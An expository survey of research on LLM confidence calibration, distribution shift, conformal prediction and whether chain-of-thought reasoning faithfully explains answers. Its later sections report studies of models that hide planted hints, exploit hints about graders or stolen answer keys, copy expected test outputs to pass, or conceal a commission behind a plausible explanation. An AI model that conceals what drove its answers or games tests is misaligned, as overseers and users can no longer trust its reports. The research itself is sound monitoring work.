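Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model agrees with itself on a wrong answer. The study used 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples per question. On difficult science questions, at least 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often and were slightly more accurate.

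GPT-4.1 is old, the questions were chosen to be difficult, and the participants did not log the exact model versions. A smaller rerun with logged versions showed the same pattern. The 48% figure should not carry over to an easier task or a stronger model, but it rules out treating 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors separately. They called a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 random samples all matched it in meaning. They measured how well several detectors separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from other errors, using four open models and two sets of factual questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

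| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

The entropy result follows almost directly from the definition. When all the samples agree, entropy is at its minimum, so these errors look at least as safe as any right answer. The other two rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those detectors to do worse. Adding token probability to agreement gives an operator only limited protection against the errors that agreement misses.

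Larger models in the study made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Reasoning may have a similar effect. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model gives five wrong answers, three of them "12" and two "15", four of the ten pairs match, so the chance is 0.4. Turning on reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller Qwen3 model.

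Reasoning also made the models more accurate, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37% to 14% on average. Users of the reasoning mode therefore see fewer errors, but the samples are more likely to agree on the errors that remain. Althoubi also tried weighting the samples by a confidence signal, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a plain majority vote.

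A different model may not share the first model's mistake. In one comparison by Tan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Asking a second model would have raised a warning on most of the others. But in Ding's exploratory test of three Claude models, two chose the same wrong options as the GPT models more often than chance would explain, so agreement between different companies' models is not independent confirmation.

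### Asking for confidence at every step

Stated confidence is the only one of these scores that needs neither token probabilities nor repeated samples. Developers of AI agents sometimes ask a model to state its confidence after each step, so that a program can have the model revisit its work when the number falls. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether the number falls when a step is wrong.

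Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, the model gave its confidence as two percentages, one for that step and one for everything so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step. Opus had found the exact step in 85 of a separate set of 100 solutions with known errors. After this selection, 2,017 attempts with an error remained.

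At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence that everything so far was correct was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It dropped by ten points or more in 8.7% of errors by the Llama model and in at most 1.6% of errors by the other three. Theron also calculated the AUROC for separating steps before the error from steps at or after it. Because late steps are more likely to follow an error, the step number alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7. When Theron removed this effect by comparing only steps at the same position, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.500, which is chance, and 0.561. Even the highest of these is far too weak for a program that has to decide when to backtrack.

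The models did respond to low confidence when someone else supplied it. Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The Llama model reached the right final answer in 20.8% of continuations after 10%, compared with 10.6% after 95%. Phi-4, the largest of the four, did so in 24.5% after 10%, compared with 2.0% after 95%. Its 24.5% rose to 38.5% when Theron also instructed it to re-examine its work if confidence was below 50%.

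Doubt did harm when the work was sound. After a correct step, the 10% tag lowered the Llama model's success rate from 81.8% to 68.8%. An external monitor that inserts such tags therefore has to be right often enough for the gains to exceed the losses. If a fraction *π* of its alarms are real errors, the average change per alarm is

*π* × 10.2 − (1 − *π*) × 13.0 percentage points

which is positive only if *π* exceeds 56%. The earlier toy detector, which raised 247 false alarms to catch 8 errors, would have made this model's results worse.

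The models in this experiment were small, and none had the kind of training that produces today's reasoning models. Theron did not test token probabilities or ask the models to review their work in a separate pass, so the results do not show whether the models lacked information about the error or had it but failed to express it as a percentage.

### What a forecasting model states and what a probe recovers

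In another 2026 experiment, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with information inside the model (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*). They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which reads news articles, forecasts events and states the probability that each forecast is right. The researchers, from Goodfire and the forecaster's developer Eternis, trained a probe to predict from one middle layer's activations whether each forecast would be right. The probe measured how activations varied together across the text, unlike a simple linear probe on one token.

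On 3,020 forecasts for held-out questions, the model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. The model was overconfident at the top of its range. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe's estimates stayed close to the observed frequencies.

But the AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, so the probe gave more accurate probabilities but was no better at picking out the wrong forecasts. The probe had also learned from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the model's stated numbers were used unadjusted. Recalibrating them on the same outcomes might have closed much of the gap. In a separate experiment on mathematics, with a model that Sarfati and colleagues had trained to state calibrated confidence, the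 ECE was 0.125 for recalibrated stated confidence and 0.143 for the probe.

Probes discriminated better than stated confidence in some of the other models. For GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model that the researchers had not trained for forecasting, the probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. The advantage persisted after they removed forecasts whose reasoning text had already revealed a probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was no longer statistically significant after a similar check.

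Stated confidence also depended little on the written reasoning. The researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer without reasoning first. Across the main test questions, its stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it stated after reasoning. The model would usually have given nearly the same number without the reasoning, so a user who sees 80% after a page of careful argument has little basis for assuming that the argument produced the number.

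### Calibration as a central target

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that developers should measure and train for calibration as seriously as they do for accuracy. They use the word more broadly than the definition above and distinguish four kinds of miscalibration:

- **Probabilistic:** a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 answers "7" more than half the time.
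- **Semantic:** a model's confidence in a claim does not match how often such claims are true.
- **Distributional:** a model asked for stories keeps producing the same few clichés.
- **Metacognitive:** a model misjudges what it can do, and so answers when it should look something up or ask for help.

The case for calibrated confidence is strongest for AI agents, because an agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or stop, and one overconfident decision can spoil everything after it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues also found no calibration metrics in the reports on the later major models they surveyed, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have appeared since.

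Making models more capable may not be enough to make them well calibrated. Hu and colleagues cite a study of models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in which the larger ones were no better calibrated in the text they generated. They add that models are often well calibrated after pretraining but lose some of that calibration when developers train them on human preferences.

Critics could also object that a preference for the number 7 and a made-up court case have different causes and need different remedies. Hu and colleagues reply that each remedy raises a calibration problem of its own. A hallucination filter, for instance, needs an accurate estimate of how likely a claim is to be false. That is true, but it means only that calibration is useful in many places, not that the failures share a cause. Hu and colleagues concede this by calling their framework diagnostic, not causal. Their practical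 proposal to report calibration alongside accuracy on every benchmark doesn't depend on the broader theory.

They answer a third objection, that users prefer direct answers to hedged ones, by arguing that a system can use a confidence score without displaying it. It might use the score to decide when to consult a source or pass the question to a person. This seems right, and the operator with the £5 check would use the score this way.

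A developer who trained only for low ECE could succeed with a model that gives the same confidence score to every answer. The Brier score, which Hu and colleagues also recommend, avoids this problem, but neither metric would reveal the rare category in the 1,000-answer example unless the developer reported results by group. A good result also applies only to inputs like those in the test, and inputs in use often differ.

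Some failures would remain even if a model were perfectly calibrated in every group that anyone thought to list. Hu and colleagues distinguish calibration from *alignment*, or whether a model behaves as people want. A model might accurately predict the consequences of an action and take it even though people would object. The copy of GPT-4o that recommended robbing a bank after being trained on bad car advice had this kind of problem, and more accurate probabilities would not have changed its recommendation.

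Calibration also depends on what counts as correct. A test that checks only final answers would count a right answer as a success even if it came from faulty evidence, as with the multimodal search systems. A coding model that copies the expected test results into its program can be 99% confident that the program will pass, and be right 99% of the time. Its confidence is calibrated for passing the tests, but the program may fail on any input outside them.

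## How confidence fails when the inputs change

Developers calibrate a model on questions whose answers they know. Customers then ask different questions, and the confidence scores remain calibrated only if the model is right as often as before at each level of confidence. Whether that happens depends on how the new questions differ from the old ones.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict whether a patient has pneumonia (the outcome *y*) from a lung scan (the input *x*). One month, the share of scans with a shadow on the lung goes up. The table gives three possible causes.

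| Type of shift | Cause of the extra shadows | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The hospital admits older patients, whose lungs show more shadows | How common each kind of scan is | How often a shadow means pneumonia |
| Label shift | A winter outbreak makes more patients ill | How common pneumonia is | How the scans of ill patients look, and those of healthy patients |
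| Concept shift | A new scanner leaves shadows on healthy lungs | How scans relate to illness | In this case, how common pneumonia is |

Covariate shift changes P(*x*) but not P(*y* | *x*), and label shift changes P(*y*) but not P(*x* | *y*). Concept shift changes the relation between *x* and *y*, so both conditional probabilities can change.

Someone who looked only at the scans could tell that something had changed, but not which of the three causes was responsible. Some concept shifts don't change the inputs. If a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, customers may still ask "Can I return a coat I bought three weeks ago?", but the right answer changes from yes to no.

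### When a rare category grows

A covariate shift can ruin calibration without making the model worse at anything. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, all with 90% confidence, accuracy was 25% in a rare category and 95.7% elsewhere. Suppose the rare category grows from 8% of questions to 30% and nothing else changes. Accuracy is now

0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × 95.7% ≈ 74%

while the reported confidence is still 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to about 0.16.

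The operator who pays £5 for a check and £40 for an undetected error would still check nothing, because the reported 10% chance of error is below the 12.5% at which a check becomes worthwhile. But errors per 1,000 answers rise from 100 to about 255, which raises their cost from £4,000 to about £10,200. Checking all 1,000 answers would cost £5,000.

An operator who counted questions by category would notice this shift and could calculate the new accuracy without checking any new answers. But the calculation requires knowing which category matters, and it assumes that accuracy within each category has stayed the same.

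### Temperature scaling

A common way to correct miscalibrated confidence scores is *temperature scaling*. The developer divides all the model's logits by a single constant, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax.

In the example "The bill comes to", the scores for "forty", "fifty" and "sixty" were 2, 1 and 0, which gave "forty" a probability of 0.67. With *T* = 2, the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "forty" falls to 0.51. With *T* = 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.87. "Forty" remains the most likely word each time, so scaling changes the model's confidence but not its top answer.

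The developer chooses *T* by minimising the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, using held-out examples with known answers. Pretraining minimises the same penalty, but this step adjusts only *T*.

The temperature reflects only the examples used to fit it. Suppose a model chooses between two options and scores its preferred option 3 points higher, which softmax converts to 95% confidence. If such answers are right 90% of the time on clean images, a temperature of 1.37 lowers the confidence to 90%. On blurred images, answers with the same 3-point difference might be right only 60% of the time. Correcting their confidence would require a temperature of 7.4, which can't be determined from the clean images.

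Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large-scale test of this problem. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities each. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, scaling lowered the median ECE across the distorted versions from 0.102 to 0.072. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its input values with random ones. For that model, scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

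Temperature scaling did no better on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 16 image models. They fitted the temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset, then added simulated cloud to the test images at five levels. At the third level, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Scaling raised average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models.

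Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because cloud hides the ground, but confidence did not fall to match. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to about zero as the cloud thickened. Tests on clean images were also little help in choosing a model. The 16 models' ECE rankings on clean images and at the third cloud level had a correlation of only 0.07.

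Scaling can also make the error considerably worse. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on identifying the food in 100 photographs, with four options for each, and then degraded the photographs in six ways. Most of these did little harm, but with brightness cut to 15% and noise added, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about the level of guessing. Its average stated confidence fell by only 0.029, and the average probability of its answer tokens by 0.057.

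On the clean photographs, the model had been slightly underconfident, stating about 90% confidence when it was right 99% of the time. The fitted temperature was therefore 0.5, which squares the odds and so raises a confidence of 90% (9 to 1) to 98.8% (81 to 1). This temperature lowered the ECE on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised it on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756.

Token probability was a useful warning until the damage became severe. At the middle level of darkness, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92. At the darkest level the AUROC was 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from chance with only about 100 photographs. The second model's accuracy also fell in the dark, from 0.97 to 0.42, but its confidence changed little. Both models are very small, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

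### Other languages

Users can greatly change a language model's inputs by writing in another language. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 23.1% for Meta's Llama 3 in languages other than English, compared with 4.6% in English.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences for software that acts on confidence scores. They tested 25 open models trained to choose between options and give a probability for each, for example to select a tool or block a harmful request. The models answered matching questions in English and 13 other languages, so differences in question difficulty did not skew the comparison.

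Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0. For each model, the researchers found the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were right. Above the same threshold, an average of 92.6% of answers were right in the other languages, and 90.0% in Tamil. A developer who reused the English threshold in Tamil would therefore accept twice the intended share of errors.

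The loss also varied between models in ways the English results did not show. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

These averages may understate the true gap, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions. In a separate comparison on identical questions, the models did better on a language model's translation than on a human's in all 23 pairings of test and language. On a Tamil reading test, accuracy was 15.3 points below English with the human translation but only 6.2 points below with the language model's. A developer who translates an English test with a language model could therefore miss more than half of the accuracy gap.

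Training may be one cause of the overconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions in widely used languages also made them more confident, but barely more accurate, in languages with little training data. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability for each correct token slightly below 100%, reduced the problem without extra data in those languages.

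Ranking and calibration can fail for different reasons. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) applied a confidence probe trained on French to other languages. They suggest that changes in the inputs mainly harm ranking, while changes in how often the model is right mainly harm calibration.

### Other subjects

Training a model to state better confidence in one subject can help in others. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, asking for its confidence before it reasoned and again after it answered. They trained the first number to match the fraction of several attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the second to match whether that particular answer was right. The table shows the results for the second number.

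| Test | Accuracy after training | ECE before training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | 78% | 0.208 | 0.028 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 |

The training reduced calibration error on every test, including those with no mathematics. But on SimpleQA, where the model was nearly always wrong, the remaining error was about ten times as large as on new mathematics problems. A larger model with 30 billion parameters did no better on SimpleQA, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.399.

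*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A model answers each of several hundred questions at least twice, and the method records whether its answers match. The method then learns to predict from a single answer how likely another attempt is to agree, and uses that prediction as the confidence score.

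The scores had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.110 on languages, mathematics problems and general questions that differed from the calibration data, compared with 0.175 for token probability. A simpler version that only adjusted token probability had an ECE of 0.140 when it was calibrated on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, which was worse than the 0.101 without any adjustment. Both versions predict whether the model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct, so they will tend to miss errors that the model makes consistently.

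### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Correct answers can be slow or expensive to obtain, so operators want to estimate accuracy from only the new inputs and the model's outputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can do this for every kind of shift. Even an operator who knows exactly how the old inputs and outcomes were distributed, and how common each new input is, cannot calculate the new accuracy without an assumption that determines how the new inputs relate to their outcomes.

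Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients originally had pneumonia. A shadow appeared on the scans of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. A model that predicted pneumonia whenever there was a shadow was right for 90% of patients. The share of scans with a shadow has now risen from 26% to 50%.

| Explanation | Consequence | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients (covariate shift) | A shadow still means pneumonia 69% of the time, and a clear scan still means no pneumonia 97% of the time | 83% |
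| Winter outbreak (label shift) | Half the patients are ill, and the model is still right for 90% of both the ill and the healthy | 90% |
| New scanner (concept shift) | 20% of patients are still ill, but 40% of healthy patients now have a shadow | 66% |

The model flags half the scans in both cases, so an operator cannot tell from its outputs which explanation is true. An operator who wrongly assumed an outbreak would believe accuracy was still 90% when it might be 66%.

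If the operator knows that only the mix of inputs has changed, they can estimate accuracy correctly by giving more weight to the old results for inputs that have become more common, as in the calculation for the growing rare category. This method works only if the old data includes every kind of input that now occurs, so reweighting results from English questions cannot estimate accuracy in Tamil.

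Garg and colleagues also proposed a method for estimating accuracy on new examples, and it often works in practice. If a model got 900 of 1,000 old examples right, the operator finds the confidence level that its scores exceeded on 900 of those 1,000. If its scores exceed that level on 800 of 1,000 new examples, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

On natural variations of ImageNet, this estimate was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence. The average errors were much larger, between 7 and 18 points, when the images showed subtypes that were absent from training. The method depends on confidence falling as accuracy falls, so it would give no warning about the growing rare category, where every answer keeps a confidence of 90%.

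### What conformal guarantees assume

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a developer has 99 questions with known answers. For each question, the developer scores the right answer as one minus the probability the model gave it, so a high score means the model did badly. The 90th smallest score becomes the limit. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than that limit.

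If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, although a poor model will tend to produce larger sets.

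Conformal prediction requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new questions is equally likely. A shift breaks this assumption. If the new questions are harder, their scores will fall in the last 10% of the ranking more than 10% of the time. Developers can reweight the old questions to correct for a covariate shift, but only if they know how much more common each kind of question has become.

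The 90% guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95.7% of common questions and 25% of rare ones. They contain the right answer 90% of the time when 8% of questions are rare, but only 74% of the time when 30% are.

Zollo and colleagues' method has a different guarantee, about how closely its scores match the rate of agreement between answers. This guarantee also assumes that the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that a shift invalidates it. Their method improved on token probability under shift in experiments, but the guarantee doesn't cover that improvement, and a different shift could reverse it.

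### Detecting a change in the inputs

A *shift detector* compares new inputs with old ones. For example, a developer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on inputs left out of its training, the two groups differ. Such a detector could pick up growth in the rare category if its questions look different from the others, but it could not detect that the shop had shortened its returns period if customers asked the same questions as before.

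A detector that flags changed inputs would also raise many alarms about harmless changes. Any reasonable detector can tell Tamil from English, but Du and colleagues found that accuracy at identifying a text's topic barely changed between languages. Qwen2-VL was still right on at least 87% of the photographs that Ferdous blurred, compressed, tilted or overexposed.

Ferdous recommends checking image quality before a photograph reaches the model. A simple brightness test would have caught the darkest images and would raise fewer false alarms than a general detector, but someone has to know beforehand that dark images are a problem.

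### Combining several models

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained from different random starting points, whose probabilities the developer averages. If three of five models give "cat" a probability of 95% and the other two give it 5%, the average is 59%. Disagreement therefore lowers confidence, but if all five models make the same error with high confidence, the average stays high.

In the ImageNet tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles of ten networks had a median ECE of 0.032, less than half the median for temperature scaling. In tests on smaller images, ensembles of five networks provided most of the benefit. Ensembles did not reduce ECE for the advertising model. Their median was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for a single network.

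Lehmann and colleagues got weaker results with satellite images. Ensembling helped somewhat under moderate cloud, but under the heaviest cloud it raised one model's ECE by 0.027. The five members of each ensemble shared one pretrained image model and differed only in the simple classifier on top, which may explain why they made similar mistakes. Fully separate networks might have done better, but training several large language models from scratch would be extremely expensive.

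The researchers also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how uncertain its predictions are. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. An operator who mostly receives clean images might reasonably keep the simple classifier.

### Checking a sample of new answers

Checking a random sample of new answers measures accuracy directly, so it can reveal a loss of accuracy from any kind of shift. A small sample is enough to detect a large drop. If accuracy has fallen from 90% to 74%, the accuracy measured on a sample of 100 answers has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so it is very unlikely to be 90% or higher.

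Fresh labels can also repair a threshold. Du and colleagues used them to choose a new threshold for each language, again aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted answers. On held-out questions, accuracy was 93.7% with 50 labels, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

The higher thresholds left more questions for a person or another system to handle. Models could accept 85% of their English answers, but to reach 95% accuracy they could accept only 73% on average in the other languages and 60% in Tamil. Part of the reason is that confidence also became worse at ranking answers, which a new threshold cannot fix. On matching questions, the AUROC fell from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil.

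The researchers also used 500 labels per language to fit a separate temperature for each language, which lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature instead overcorrected, leaving the models underconfident by 2.1 points. Temperature scaling can therefore work after a shift if the developer has labelled examples from the new conditions.

A random sample of 50 answers will include only about four to questions from a category that makes up 8% of all questions, so an operator who suspects a particular category should sample it separately. The results go out of date when the inputs change again, so the operator has to keep sampling.

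Labels are less reliable where people disagree about the right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the full range of human judgements. The temperatures fitted to the full range were 1.26 to 3.48 times as high across nine combinations of model and dataset. The models were small, but the result suggests that recording only one label per example can leave a model too confident on questions people disagree about.

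## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

An operator who has no checked answers from the new conditions can still read the model's chain of thought. If it contains an obvious mistake, the operator can reject the answer without knowing the right one. But sound reasoning is good evidence for the answer only if it reflects how the model reached that answer.

### What faithfulness means

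An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a travel company's AI assistant recommends the Hotel Bristol, explaining that it is near the station and has good reviews. The assistant's instructions include a note that the Bristol pays the company a commission. If the assistant would have recommended a different hotel without the note, its explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the commission.

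The explanation is still *plausible*, meaning a reader would find it convincing. It is also correct, since the hotel is near the station and well reviewed. A faithful explanation can also be wrong. If the assistant misreads a price of £95 as £59 and recommends the hotel as the cheapest, the text contains an error but shows what produced the recommendation. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, criticise detectors that treat bad reasoning as a sign of unfaithfulness, because either can occur without the other.

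*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can help a monitor catch misbehaviour even if it is an incomplete record of the model's computation. For example, someone looking for undisclosed commissions needs the text to mention the commission, but doesn't need a full account of how the assistant compared 40 hotels.

Nobody has an independent record of a model's real reasoning to compare with its written reasoning. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question, changing the written reasoning or reading the model's activations.

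### Planting a hint

The most common test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases discloses the hint.

If a hint changes 30 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 30, the disclosure rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

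Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the pattern, but their explanations gave other reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned using them in under 2% of cases.

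Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach the answer. The table leaves out a sixth hint, which only reordered the options.

| Planted hint | Answers changed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
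| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Neither a model's size nor the length of its reasoning reliably predicted its disclosure rate. OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest chains of thought but ranked tenth of 12, while GPT-OSS 120B wrote some of the shortest and ranked second.

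The rates depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. Young also scored the same texts with a method that counted any matching keyword, such as "professor", as disclosure and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% with this method and 53.9% with Claude. The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but Claude often classified it as reaching the answer on other grounds. Someone could use nearly all of these texts to detect the hint, but could trust only about half to explain the model's answer.

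Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 39% from the earlier study. More explicit hints, a different judging standard and updates to the model could all have contributed. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Many companies now hide or summarise the raw reasoning, so their customers may be in the same position as people who see only the final answer.

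An answer that changes after a hint may also have changed by chance. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave models hints towards the right answer on problems the models had just got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, first answered E, then after a hint produced a clean derivation of B that never mentioned the hint, which looks like unfaithful reasoning. But when the researchers asked again without hints, the models solved 59% of the problems on which a hint had appeared to change the answer, so some of the changes would probably have happened anyway. Chance is less of a problem in Young's experiment because a model is unlikely to land on a randomly chosen wrong answer by luck.

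*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper, raises another objection. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because the rest of the text may still matter. The paper replaces all of the reasoning that failed the hint test with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the text had contributed to it. This is a reasonable defence of the text as part of the computation, but the text would still not tell a traveller about the hotel's commission.

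Models may be less likely to omit the hints that matter most for monitoring. In Young's results, models most often disclosed the two hints that involved gaming the grader or stealing answers. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. However, planted hints like these are unusually blatant, and real opportunities to cheat might not be so explicit.

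### Changing the reasoning text

Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests.

| Change to the text | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off early and make the model answer | Whether the later reasoning affects the answer | Large differences between tests |
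| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Whether the answer depends on what the text states | Large differences between tests |
| Replace it with dots | Whether extra computing time alone improves answers | No improvement |
| Reword it | Whether the exact phrasing carries hidden information | Accuracy about the same |

One algebra question stated that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. With the changed figure, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

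The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on that set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. This is probably because the model needed the reasoning for algebra but not for easy science. Writing out its reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems, while its accuracy on the easiest science test was 96% with or without it.

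Written reasoning can influence a model's answer without improving it. On a logic test, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet that test ranked second of eight for how much the answers depended on the written reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often written reasoning changed the answer. On seven of the eight tests, it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. A larger model can answer more questions directly, so it depends less on the written reasoning. These models are old, and their reasoning averaged only four sentences, whereas current models often write thousands of tokens.

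A model can fail the inserted-mistake test for a good reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a model that could answer a simple question directly but finds a mistake in its written reasoning. Users would presumably want it to give the right answer anyway, but under this test that counts as unfaithful because the answer no longer follows from the text.

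### Why removing steps can score backwards

A related test deletes one step of the reasoning at a time. The score is the average change in the probability of the model's answer, and a high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning.

A test that removes one reasoning step at a time and measures the change in the answer's probability can rate a rationalisation as far more faithful than a real solution. Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps and gives its answer a probability of 0.95. With one step missing, it can still work out the answer from the other two, so the probability falls only to 0.93, 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the step, an average change of 0.03. Now suppose a hint supplied the answer and the model wrote three steps leading to it, again giving it a probability of 0.95. With one step missing, little else supports that answer, so the probability falls to 0.50, 0.60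 or 0.70, an average change of 0.35.

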